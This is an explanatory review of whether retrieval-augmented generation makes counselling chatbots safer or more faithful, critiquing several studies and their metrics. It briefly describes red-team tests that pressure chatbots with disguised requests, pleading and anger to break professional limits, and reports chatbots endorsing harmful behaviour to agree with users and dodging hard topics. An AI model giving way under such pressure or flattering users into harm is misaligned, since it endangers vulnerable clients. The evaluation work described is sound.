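# Retrieval-augmented generation in counselling: does grounding replies in past conversations make them safer or more faithful?

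## How a chatbot retrieves past counselling conversations, and what safer and more faithful mean

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, texts to draw on while it writes. When a message arrives, a search program looks for related items in a collection of texts called the retrieval store. It adds what it finds to the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. Businesses use RAG to answer questions from their own documents. In counselling, the store sometimes holds full or partial transcripts of past conversations between counsellors and people seeking help, so the chatbot replies with a few similar conversations in its prompt. A Dutch suicide helpline has tried a version without a chatbot, in which human counsellors see the retrieved conversations and write the reply themselves.

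Language models sometimes invent things, and giving them a text to draw on might prevent that. Counselling is also hard to do well, and a skilled counsellor's earlier reply to a similar message might serve as a pattern. But "safer" and "more faithful" each have several meanings in this field, and researchers first devised retrieval-augmented generation for a different kind of text than counselling transcripts.

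### Origins in factual question answering

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced RAG because language models can hallucinate, or invent content and present it as fact, and because the facts they hold are hard to look up or correct. Training spreads those facts across the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and had their system fetch the best few for each question. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for a much larger closed-book model, which answers without any retrieved text. The researchers could also replace the passages without retraining the system. When they asked who had held various offices in 2016, it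 got 70% right with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and 12% with a 2018 copy.

A year later, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) applied the method to chat in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. On topics new to the models, raters from the same laboratory found some false content in 68.2% of replies from a model without retrieval and in 7.9% of replies from the best retrieval system. However, they rated only 78.0% of that system's replies as engaging, compared with 85.5% without retrieval. Shuster and colleagues attributed such drops to some models sticking too closely to the retrieved text.

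That original case for RAG was based on models that were tiny by present standards, but the tasks matter more here. In every one of them, a reader could use a stored passage to determine whether a sentence was true. Lewis and colleagues distinguished their method from an older one called retrieve-and-edit, in which a program finds a similar past input and adapts the output that went with it to the new case. They wrote that their own system retrieved evidence rather than related training pairs. A chatbot that looks up how a counsellor once answered a similar message is closer to retrieve-and-edit, so we can infer little about it from the early results on hallucination.

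### From transcript to reply

Past chats are first split into segments, because a counselling chat often covers several problems and a search over whole chats would match on a mixture of them. Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2021), in *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline*, slid a five-message window over each chat, one message at a time. Messages one to five made the first segment, messages two to six the second, and so on. They got 1,286,659 segments from 17,773 chats at the helpline 113 Suicide Prevention. The overlap keeps exchanges from being split between segments, but it also fills the store with near-duplicates.

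Choosing a segment size is difficult in counselling because people in distress rarely put a complete thought into one message. "It got worse after that" is unclear without the earlier messages. In *FTA-Mem*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model count the pieces of factual information in two sets of long dialogues. It counted 0.80 per turn in emotional-support talk and 1.11 in general conversation. They argue that a summary of a whole session loses details such as a changed plan, while single turns break one situation into fragments. Their system starts a new segment when the topic or mood shifts.

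Developers also have to choose which conversations the chatbot can retrieve. For a later version of the Dutch tool, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*, kept only chats that help-seekers had rated positively. They replaced names with generic labels and used additional software to mask places and third parties. This left 3,816 chats and 91,252 possible suggestions. The tool displayed each suggestion with the three messages that preceded it. Positive ratings are a sensible but limited filter, because one person's satisfaction with a conversation doesn't show that the same words would suit someone else.

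Next, an embedding model turns each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers made so that texts alike in meaning get similar lists. The lists are long: the embedding model that Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used produces 1,536 numbers for each text. The system stores every list beside its text. When a new message comes in, the same embedding model converts it too, often together with the few messages before it. The search program can then compare the new list, *q*, with each stored list, *d*. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

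$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

An invented example shows how retrieval works and how it can go wrong. Suppose three numbers represent each text. The first measures how much the text is about sleep, and the second how much it is about a new job. The third is positive if things are getting worse and negative if they are getting better. A client writes that she has been sleeping worse since starting a new job, and her message becomes (2, 2, 1). The store holds two transcripts. One, about a man who is sleeping better in a new job, becomes (2, 2, −1). The other, about a woman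 who is sleeping much worse and never mentions work, becomes (1, 0, 2).

For the man, the products add up to 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, both lists have length 3, and the similarity is 7/9 = 0.78. For the woman, the products add up to 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, the lengths are 3 and √5, and the similarity is 4/(3√5) = 0.60. The man's transcript ranks first because it matches the message on two subjects, even though it contradicts the message on the point that should decide the reply. The counsellor in that transcript was presumably congratulating him. Real embeddings have no single number labelled "better or worse", so the error is harder to spot, but shared topics can still raise the similarity more than a difference in meaning lowers it.

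BM25 is an older ranking method that needs no embeddings. It scores a stored text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight, so it is good at finding drug names but poor at matching "can't drop off" with "insomnia". Some systems combine its ranking with the embedding-based one.

After ranking, the system adds the k highest-ranked texts, called the top-k, to the prompt. *Reasoning Over Recall* (Al Kafi, Moni and Banshal, 2026) does this in about the simplest way possible, using a store of therapy dialogues. Its prompt first tells the model to act as an empathetic mental health counsellor, then instructs it to "Use the following context to answer the user." The retrieved texts follow (two according to the paper's list of settings, three according to its description of the pipeline), then the user's message and a space for the answer. The model then generates its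 reply one word or part of a word at a time.

This procedure does not alter the model. Lewis and colleagues trained their text generator and the part of the search that encodes the question, but Al Kafi and colleagues did not change any model's weights, and this is now the common arrangement. *Large language models for mental health* (Triantafyllopoulos, Terhorst and colleagues, 2024), a review for psychologists, describes RAG as a form of automatic prompting. Retrieval can therefore affect replies, for better or worse, only through the words in the prompt.

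A fair test of retrieval keeps the model and the instructions fixed and varies only the retrieved text. If a study also changes the instructions or adds a planning step, any improvement may have nothing to do with the transcripts. A model may also make little use of the retrieved text. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions correctly, so it must have drawn on knowledge stored in its weights.

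A better search also doesn't guarantee a reply that stays closer to the retrieved passages. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 122 configurations on general factual questions. The choice of embedding model was one of the main influences on the quality of the retrieved passages, but it had no significant effect on how closely the answers followed them. Nobody has shown that the same holds for counselling, but the finding is a reason not to treat good search results as a sign of good replies.

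### What the store holds

The procedure is the same whatever the texts are, which makes it easy to overlook how differently they bear on a reply.

Some stores hold facts and guidelines. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) describes a store of 40 documents from public mental-health resources, covering coping advice, explanations of psychological problems, and safety. BM25 is used to search them in chunks. A passage from such a store can back up a claim. If a reply states that panic attacks usually pass within minutes, a reader can check that against the guideline. Lewis and colleagues designed RAG for this use, though they used Wikipedia rather than a clinic's leaflets.

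Other stores hold examples of how to reply. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reframe Your Life Story*, built a simulated therapist for narrative therapy, a method in which clients learn to retell their lives in a less defeating way. The system first decides which stage the therapy has reached. It then uses that stage and the client's message to search a store of expert replies, and puts the five closest into the prompt with instructions to match their style. These replies don't need to be true of the present client, because the model is meant to copy only their style.

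The third possibility is a store of the same client's earlier sessions, which serves as a memory. Liu and colleagues' system is of this type, and records what happened in each situation, when it held true and how the client felt about it, with a pointer to the original words. *PsychAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a client profile, which the system revises after every session, and a running set of session summaries. Here a retrieved text is evidence about the person in the conversation, but it can go out of date. A client who was living with her parents in March may have moved by June, so Liu and colleagues also record when a later memory updates or contradicts an earlier one.

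A transcript of someone else's counselling is an example of how a counsellor answered another person. It is not evidence about the client who is writing now, nor is it good evidence that the answer was right unless somebody has checked. A language model receives all these texts in the same form, as words in a prompt, so only the instructions can specify how to use them. Al Kafi and colleagues instruct the model to use the "context", which would suit a guideline, but their store mixes real counselling sessions with anonymous community conversations and synthetic dialogues, and the prompt does not specify that the people in them are strangers to the user.

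### Faithful to what

In research on RAG, "faithfulness" usually means agreement between a reply and the retrieved text. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts an answer as unfaithful if it contradicts the text, for example by giving a different dose, or adds a clinical claim that the text does not support. Omissions and refusals to answer may be unhelpful, but they do not count as unfaithful because they do not invent anything.

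An answer can score high on this kind of faithfulness and still be poor. Bal and Puhan had a language model judge answers to 250 biomedical questions. Mean faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval, depending on the search method, and 0.978 without it, because answers written without retrieved text had no text to contradict. The higher score did not mean that these answers were more trustworthy, and the same judge gave them 0.287 for addressing the question, compared with about 0.7 with retrieval.

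Faithfulness to the retrieved text is different from factual accuracy. *Orbit AI* (2026), on a question-answering system for businesses, points out that a response can be faithful and still wrong, for instance when it correctly reports that the evidence is missing but the question had an answer. A response can also contain the right answer alongside unsupported claims. If the retrieved text is mistaken, a reply that repeats it accurately will be faithful but false. This is especially likely with old transcripts, since no one updates them when their advice goes out of date.

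Therapists also use "fidelity" to mean keeping to a counselling method, and specialists have built scales to rate it. Yang and colleagues, for example, scored their cognitive-behavioural sessions on the CTRS, a scale for the skills of cognitive therapy, and used different scales for other schools of therapy. A store of expert replies might help a chatbot keep to a method, because method shows in how a counsellor phrases a question, and a model can pick up phrasing from examples.

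Last, a reply can be faithful or unfaithful to what this client has said. A reply can agree with the retrieved text and still be unfaithful to the client, as in this invented exchange. A client writes, "I can't face Sunday lunch at Mum's since my brother died." The search returns a transcript in which another client dreaded family meals after her divorce, and her counsellor suggested asking her brother to sit next to her. The chatbot replies, "Family meals can feel unbearable after a loss. Could you ask your brother to sit next to you?"

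A checker that compares the reply with the transcript finds the family meals, the loss and the brother in both, and passes it. Asking a relative for support is also ordinary counselling advice, but to this client the suggestion is appalling. Suppose the chatbot had instead ignored the transcript and asked what Sundays used to be like when her brother was there. That reply uses what the client said and nothing from the retrieved text, so a strict checker might well mark it down as unsupported. When the store holds other people's conversations, a low faithfulness score can be a sign that the reply was appropriate.

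### Safe in which sense

"Safe" has likewise come to mean different things. In *TrustMH-Bench*, a set of tests for mental-health chatbots, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "safety" to mean only the ability to withstand prompts designed to draw out harmful or forbidden content. They take requests that break professional norms, disguise them with 13 kinds of trick, and count how often the model refuses.

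Xiong and colleagues separately test how well the model responds to a person at risk of suicide. The model has to recognise the crisis, judge how serious it is, and then move from ordinary support to urgent help or referral. A judge rates the response from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). A refusal test does not measure this skill. Suppose someone writes that he wants to die and asks which medicines are dangerous in overdose. A bare refusal rightly withholds the information but leaves him without support. Good practice would be to decline, ask whether he is in danger now, and direct him to people who can help immediately.

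Skill in a counselling method does not ensure safety either. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared language models with human peer counsellors in cognitive-behavioural sessions. The models continued when users disclosed self-harm, substance use or specific disorders that the models may not have been able to handle, and they endorsed harmful behaviour to agree with the user. The CTRS has no item for such failures. A chatbot could therefore learn a therapist's technique from retrieved examples and score well on the scale, yet continue with a client it should have referred elsewhere.

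Professional limits in counselling include knowing when to refer a client, leaving decisions to the client, and not becoming the client's friend or only confidant. In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) drew 106 such principles from Chinese laws and professional codes and wrote 1,058 scenarios to test them. A simulated user pressed the model for up to 15 turns by pleading, citing authorities or getting angry, while a search procedure looked for the kind of pressure most likely to work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a principle in 7.47% of its first replies and in 31.00% of full dialogues. For ChatCounselor, a model trained specially for counselling, the rates were 66.73% and 94.14%.

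These rates come from dialogues that deliberately pressured the chatbot harder than ordinary users will, and another language model judged the failures. About three-quarters of GPT-5.5's failures came after an acceptable first reply, so a study that scores single replies, with or without retrieval, would have missed them.

Of the different senses of "safe", retrieval affects confidentiality most directly. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn that language models can disclose material from their training data and are poor at judging what may be shared in which setting. Retrieving transcripts makes disclosure easier, because it puts another client's words in the model's prompt, and the model may repeat them to a stranger even if it has not memorised them. The Dutch helpline's masking of names and places lowers that risk but cannot remove it, since a neighbour may still recognise someone from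 an unusual bereavement or a dispute at a small workplace.

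## Four small models given retrieved therapy transcripts

The study by Al Kafi and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of retrieved transcripts in counselling, but the researchers designed it to compare types of model. They wanted to know whether a general-purpose model or one fine-tuned (trained further) on mental-health conversations writes better replies when both use retrieval. Every model therefore received transcripts with every message.

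### The set-up and the scores

The store, a mix of real and synthetic conversations, came from a public dataset of more than 510,000 turns on subjects including panic disorder, sleep and suicide prevention. Al Kafi and colleagues embedded about 99.9% of the dataset with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, free embedding model, and held back 50 difficult prompts for the test. For each prompt, the model received the two or three texts with the highest cosine similarity as "context".

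The two general-purpose models were Qwen2.5-3B, from Alibaba, and Phi-3-Mini, from Microsoft. The two fine-tuned models, MentalHealthBot and TherapyBot, are about twice as large and are based on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. All four ran in a compressed 4-bit format that suits a home computer.

An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, scored each reply for empathy from 1 (dismissive) to 5 (highly empathetic) and gave it a pass or fail for safety. Three students also rated 50 replies from each model, but only for empathy.

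| Model | Weights (billions) | Empathy, LLM judge | Empathy, students | Safety passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.0 | 3.72 | 3.65 | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 | 3.50 | 3.45 | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| MentalHealthBot | 7.0 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| TherapyBot | 7.0 | 3.24 | 3.10 | 50 of 50 (100%) |

Qwen's lead of almost half a point over the fine-tuned models is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Al Kafi and colleagues attribute it to better reasoning over the retrieved text. However, the general-purpose models are around a year newer than Llama 2, and models improved a great deal over that time, which could also explain the lead. Comparing Qwen with a fine-tuned copy of itself would have separated the two explanations.

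The size of the students' preference is also in doubt. Al Kafi and colleagues call it large, on the strength of a Kendall's W of 0.62. W runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the models come out in the same order. It follows directly from another figure they report, a Friedman χ² of 18.42. If each of the 50 prompts gives one ranking of the four models, then

$$W=\frac{\chi^2}{50\times(4-1)}=\frac{18.42}{150}\approx 0.12$$

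On the paper's own scale, 0.12 is a small effect. Counting one ranking per student doesn't reconcile the two figures, because χ² cannot exceed 9 with three rankings. Either one of the figures is wrong or the test grouped the ratings some other way.

### A reply in the shape of a transcript

Al Kafi and colleagues print one of Phi-3's bad replies, to a user who had written about feeling worried and noticing continuous criticism. The reply begins with the label "Recent Criticism" and the quotation "You're not handling things well". A second label, "Therapist Response", is followed by the word "Nothing". The reply ends with a remark about having the power to realise the need to change.

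This is a fragment of a case record, with headings for the problem and for what the therapist said. The user had not quoted anyone, so the criticism in quotation marks is invented, and it is cruel to send to somebody who already feels criticised.

Phi-3 may have replied in this form because it had just received two or three therapy transcripts, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. The prompt did little to prevent this, since it didn't identify the transcripts as other people's conversations. Al Kafi and colleagues don't print the transcripts that Phi-3 received, so we can't tell whether the quotation repeats a stranger's words from one of them or whether Phi-3 made it up. We also don't know whether Phi-3 would have replied in this form with no transcripts in the prompt.

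Qwen's reply to the same message said that the criticism was understandably causing stress and asked about specific situations. It's a much better reply, but Qwen could have written the printed part without a transcript.

### Whether the transcripts made a difference

The study did not test the models without retrieval, so it cannot show whether the transcripts improved the replies, made them worse or had no effect. Running the same 50 prompts through the four models with the "context" left empty would have taken only 200 more replies. Feng and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their simulated narrative therapist.

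Al Kafi and colleagues write that Qwen consistently drew on the transcripts, while the fine-tuned models ignored them and gave stock advice such as "Have you tried breathing exercises". They don't report how often either happened, or any measure of overlap between replies and transcripts. The stock advice is weak evidence that the models ignored the transcripts, because a store with thousands of turns about anxiety and stress very likely contains suggestions to try breathing exercises, and a model could have been following one of those.

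A model of this size may not make good use of retrieved text. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested Qwen2.5-3B in the same 4-bit format on factual questions. The model gave the exact answer to 19.5% of 200 questions without retrieval and to 12.0% with passages from an embedding-based search. The search was poor, so Pandey also tried passages certain to contain the answer. With these, the model correctly answered 12.8% of the questions it had previously missed but failed 45.6% of those it had previously answered correctly. In 73% of its failures with these passages, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In a separate test with the embedding-based search, telling the model it could ignore the passage hardly helped.

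Pandey's strict scoring could count a correct but wordy answer as wrong. Picking up a counsellor's tone might also need less precision than finding a name in a passage. The experiment doesn't show that transcripts harmed the replies in Al Kafi and colleagues' study. But Qwen may have written good replies in spite of the transcripts, so we can't assume that they helped.

In their abstract, Al Kafi and colleagues recommend a strong general model "so long as the answer is already grounded in clinical evidence". Their experiment did not test that condition. The retrieval store held only conversations, though some covered suicide-prevention protocols. They describe the synthetic dialogues as professionally certified but don't explain what the certification involved, and they report no check of the advice in the real sessions or the community conversations. They also did not measure how faithful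 the replies were to the transcripts.

### A small model as judge

The judge was a version of the winning model. Al Kafi and colleagues hid the models' names from it, but this may have done little to prevent bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. This included two newer Qwen models, whose answers came last overall. Showing the names reduced the bias by only about 8%, so the models were probably responding to familiar style or formatting.

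For Qwen2.5-3B, though, the main problem may be difficulty telling which answer is better, rather than self-preference. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at general requests for which a neutral panel had judged Qwen's answer worse than a rival's. Qwen still gave its own answer 41.4% of the vote on average. But when the researchers replaced Qwen's answer with an equally poor one from another model, Qwen favoured that one slightly more. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models that did badly at a task in mathematics, factual questions or programming also tended to judge it badly.

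The students' ratings are also evidence against self-preference in the judge. The judge scored Qwen 0.07 points higher than the students did, compared with 0.11 for MentalHealthBot and 0.14 for TherapyBot. A judge biased towards models like itself should have shown the largest gap for Qwen. The ranking on empathy therefore probably doesn't depend on the choice of judge, if the students' ratings are a good standard.

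The three students agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but they may still be wrong about what helps a client. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), which used trained psychology students as raters, warns against treating agreement with them as agreement with clinicians. Clinicians are not a firm standard either. In a small check for *EMPATH* (2026), a set of tests for emotional-support chatbots, two clinicians' preference scores matched in only 47% of 17 cases.

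*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on which qualities an LLM judge can score. Three experts with psychiatric training rated ten replies to each of 1,000 mental-health messages on seven qualities. Four LLM judges, all far stronger than Qwen2.5-3B, rated the same replies. Badawi and colleagues averaged the scores for each model and calculated an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when a judge orders the models exactly as the experts do and near 0 when the two orderings are unrelated.

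| Quality | Correlation with experts, lowest to highest judge | Judge's average score minus experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The figures for empathy look good, but they are imprecise because there were only nine models to rank. For GPT-4o as judge, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89. All four judges also gave higher empathy scores than the experts did, by more than Qwen's lead over the fine-tuned models in Al Kafi and colleagues' study. The comparison still holds if a judge raises every model's score equally, but if it favours a particular style, such as fluent sympathy, the ranking may reflect that style.

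*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) gives a reason to suspect the second. Its researchers tested 19 counselling chatbots on simulated clients, some of whom resisted the counsellor. LLM judges scored general-purpose models above specialised ones on most measures, the same ranking Al Kafi and colleagues found. The general-purpose models kept their clients cooperative in more than 70% of turns, which the researchers attribute to avoiding difficult topics rather than handling resistance well. Neither a judge nor a student can see this avoidance in a single reply, where a warm sentence and an open question are usually enough to make a good impression.

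### Safety as a single pass or fail

Phi-3 scored 96% and the other models 100%, a difference of two replies that could easily be due to chance. A perfect score on 50 prompts isn't strong evidence of safety either, because a model that fails one reply in 20 will still pass all 50 about 8% of the time. Al Kafi and colleagues also don't report how many of the prompts involved any danger, which matters because a reply to someone with ordinary work stress can hardly fail a safety test.

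The researchers counted a reply as unsafe if it failed to address self-harm or gave dangerous medical advice. Yet they attribute Phi-3's failures to invented quotations and dismissive advice, which that criterion doesn't cover. The reply about criticism, which they label unsafe, involves neither self-harm nor medicine. It deserved to fail, but the judge or the researchers must have applied a broader standard than the stated one, and we can't tell whether they applied it to the other models' replies.

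Safety was also the quality on which Badawi and colleagues' judges agreed least with the experts. This may be partly because the experts rated nearly everything as safe, with averages between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5 for the nine models, which left little difference to detect. Harder conversations produce more failures, but judges disagree about them. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score the same 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations that escalated towards crisis or dependence. Google's Gemini marked 9.7% of replies in crisis turns as failures, and Anthropic's Claude marked 30.8%. The only human check was one psychologist who had helped design the test, so the study doesn't establish which judge was right, but it does show that a safety pass rate can depend heavily on which model does the scoring.

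A high rate of agreement with experts can also be misleading. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM judge and two experts agreed in 78% to 87% of cases on whether a counselling dialogue was harmful, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

More specific criteria seem to help raters agree. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies to distressed and deluded users, trained annotators and an LLM judge scored several safety items separately. Agreement on these items was 0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.31 to 0.55 for aspects of empathy. A test of retrieved transcripts could include items for the harms that transcripts make more likely, such as revealing another client's private information or giving advice that fits only that client's life. Al Kafi and colleagues' criterion covers neither. A reply that told a bereaved woman to ask her dead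 brother for support would have passed, because it contains no medical advice and she had not mentioned self-harm.

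## A simulated narrative therapist with and without expert example replies

Feng and colleagues had people talk to a simulated narrative therapist with or without its retrieval step, a comparison missing from the study of four small models. The version with retrieval got higher ratings on three of four qualities. This is the strongest evidence so far that retrieved examples can improve a counselling chatbot. However, the retrieval store held single replies that illustrate good practice, so we can't assume that transcripts of ordinary sessions would help as much.

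### From the stage of therapy to a reply

Michael White and David Epston founded narrative therapy on the idea that people make sense of their lives through stories. Someone in distress can get stuck in a story that leaves out whatever doesn't fit the problem. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as a coward may have forgotten the day she stood up to a bullying manager. The therapist asks questions that help her remember such events, so that she can tell a different story about herself.

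Feng and colleagues divide this work into four stages. The therapist first builds trust, then helps the client to talk about the problem as something separate from herself, which narrative therapists call externalisation. In re-authoring, the therapist and client look for events that contradict the problem story and ask what those events show about her values. Re-membering is about how she and the important people in her life have shaped one another. Each stage has two to four levels of reflection, 13 in all. Re-membering, for instance, starts with what a grandmother taught the client and ends with how the client has influenced who someone else became.

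Each time the client writes, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picks the stage and the level, and the search query combines these with the client's message. The search finds the five most similar expert replies, and GPT-4o then rewrites a draft reply in their tone, in at most three sentences, with one question.

Ordinary similarity search tends to match topics, and adding the stage to the query could correct this. Suppose a client writes, "I finally told my sister I can't lend her any more money." On topic alone, the nearest replies might be about debt or family quarrels. If the query also names the re-authoring stage, the search is more likely to find an example from Feng and colleagues: "You stood up to fear that day—what made that possible?" This reply doesn't mention money or sisters, but a narrative therapist might well ask it at this point.

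The search depends on GPT-4o choosing the right stage, but Feng and colleagues don't report how often a therapist would agree with its choice. GPT-4o had a similar task in *Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), where it chose one of eight strategies for the counsellor's next reply. Its choice matched the dataset's label only 36.2% of the time. Another language model produced those labels, so some mismatches may have been reasonable choices.

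### The participants' ratings

The main test had 200 participants aged 18 to 30, mostly students, with 20 using each of ten systems. Seven systems were ordinary models prompted to act as a narrative therapist. The other three were the full system, a version without retrieval, and a version with neither retrieval nor levels of reflection. Each participant talked with one system about a personal difficulty for at least 30 minutes, without knowing which system it was, and then rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

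| Quality | GPT-4o with a plain prompt | Stages only | Stages and levels | Stages, levels and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring the client | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 3.09 |
| Separating the client from the problem | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.92 | 3.11 |
| Reframing the client's story | 2.52 | 2.65 | 2.74 | 3.42 |
| Reconnecting with others | 2.49 | 2.63 | 2.69 | 3.37 |
| Average | 2.72 | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.25 |

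Retrieval accounts for most of the full system's lead over plain GPT-4o. It added 0.38 points to the average, while stages and levels together added 0.15. The plain prompt is a poor baseline because it told GPT-4o to chat like a close friend and offer simple comfort to people who felt down, so the last two columns are the fairer comparison.

Even these two versions may differ in more than the examples. The full system rewrites a draft, and Feng and colleagues don't say whether the version without retrieval did too. Rewriting might have helped by itself, although Wang and colleagues found no sign of this in CBT. When they had GPT-4o-mini revise its own drafts, the replies became less like the reference replies in their dataset, partly because the revisions focused on empathy.

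With 20 people per group, chance could explain much of the difference in these ratings, and Feng and colleagues report no standard deviations or significance tests for them. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.68-point gain in reframing would run from about 0.04 to 1.32. On that assumption, retrieval probably helped, but the benefit could be tiny or very large. The 0.19-point gain in separating the client from the problem could easily be due to chance.

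The questionnaire also limits what a high rating can mean. One of the statements for reconnecting was "The conversation helped me consider important relationships in my life." A chatbot that asks about somebody's grandmother will do well on that item even if the question doesn't help them, so the ratings are better evidence that GPT-4o followed the method of narrative therapy than that it helped anyone. Examples are an obvious way to get a model to follow a method, but GPT-4o already reassures people without them, which would explain why reassurance didn't improve. Newer models may also know the method well enough to gain less from examples.

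Participants gave their ratings straight after a single session, so the study can't show whether any benefit lasted. They had also received a short introduction to the principles of narrative therapy, which may have taught them what a good session should contain.

In a follow-up, 30 people aged 19 to 42 each talked to every version of the system about the same personal topic, which removes the differences between people that make small groups unreliable. Conversations with the full system lasted 57 turns, against 42 with plain GPT-4o. Participants wrote more per turn (38.8 words against 31.5) and the chatbot wrote less (66.1 against 113.0). The full system also got further into the later stages than the other versions, with 20.1% of its conversations in re-authoring and 14.9% in re-membering.

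However, those percentages are based on GPT-4o's own classification of which stage it has reached. People who discuss the same problem several times are also likely to say different things by the last conversation, and Feng and colleagues don't report the order in which participants used the versions. The ratings they cite alongside the follow-up come from the main test.

Feng and colleagues also tested the full system and the seven ordinary models on 260 simulated clients, with GPT-4o playing both the client and the supervisor who scored the session. Every system got a higher average score than it had from people. The full system scored 3.71, compared with 3.25 from people, and DeepSeek-V3, one of the ordinary models, scored 3.57, compared with 2.59. They suggest that simulated clients are too compliant.

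This doesn't undermine the result for retrieval, because only human raters judged the ablation. That was a good decision, since an LLM judge can prefer the worse version in an ablation. In *PatientAct* (2026), a study of simulated clients, the LLM judge preferred a version of the simulator with one component removed, while human raters scored that version lower than the full one on all five qualities.

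### Counting innovative moments

Feng and colleagues also analysed what the participants said by looking for innovative moments, a measure from psychotherapy research. An innovative moment occurs when the client says something that departs from the problem story. At level 1, the client gains some distance from the problem. For example, someone who has been afraid of public places might report going to the cinema. At level 2, the client describes how she has changed or extends the change to other parts of her life. Someone who has learned to say no might plan to stop accepting overtime in silence.

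Trained coders marked ten sessions from each system without knowing which system had produced them. Innovative moments made up 29.7% of the dialogue with retrieval and 27.0% without it. With retrieval, level 2 moments rose from 14.5% to 19.4%, while level 1 moments fell from 12.5% to 10.3%. This looks encouraging, because Feng and colleagues cite research linking more advanced moments to better results in therapy.

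Nearly all of the rise at level 2 came from one type, actions that carry a change into the future or into another part of life. These rose from 4.2% to 8.7%. A chatbot can produce more of them simply by asking clients about their plans, whether or not the clients will carry them out. The version with stages but no levels had 6.5%, so the figure apparently fell by a third when the researchers added levels and then doubled when they added retrieval. Swings this large suggest that ten sessions are too few.

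The formula is a further problem, because it makes the result depend on how much the chatbot writes:

$$\text{salience}=\frac{\text{client's words in innovative moments}}{\text{all of the client's words}+\text{all of the therapist's words}}$$

If a client writes 40 words and 15 of them belong to an innovative moment, those 15 words make up 14% of the exchange when the chatbot replies in 66 words and 10% when it replies in 113. Retrieval could therefore raise the percentage just by shortening the chatbot's replies.

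Feng and colleagues may not have used the formula as printed. In the follow-up, the participants' words made up 21.8% of their conversations with plain GPT-4o, and the reported total for GPT-4o in the main test is 21.9%. Unless GPT-4o's replies were much shorter in the main test, the formula could give that total only if nearly every word from the client counted as an innovative moment. The *SPEAKS study*, a trial of a therapy for anorexia, avoids the problem by measuring the percentage of session time.

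*Differences Between Subclinical Ruminators and Reflectors in Narrating Autobiographical Memories* also describes a third level of the coding scheme, at which the person explains both what has changed and what made the change possible. Feng and colleagues accept either explanation alone at level 2, so a high score in their test doesn't show that clients had connected the two.

### What the examples may have contributed

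The sample replies that Feng and colleagues print are mostly questions, which are probably safer to reuse than advice because they contain fewer claims that could be false of the next client. Instructing the model to rewrite a draft also helps, because it then takes only the style from the examples and keeps the content of the draft.

The replies also went through some selection, since the store is meant to represent expert practice, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many replies it holds, who wrote them or how they were chosen. It's also unclear whether the search was necessary, because with only 13 levels, developers could write five fixed examples for each one and paste them into the prompt. Feng and colleagues didn't test that, or a search that left the stage out of the query, so the benefit may have come from having good examples of any kind in the prompt.

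The stage may not matter most. When Feng and colleagues added stages to plain GPT-4o, the ratings rose by only 0.10 on average. *EmoStage* (2025) describes a Japanese counselling system that scored well with an LLM judge. The system lost some of its advantage without its recognition of the counselling phase, but it did worse than the ordinary model it was built on without its reading of the client's psychological state.

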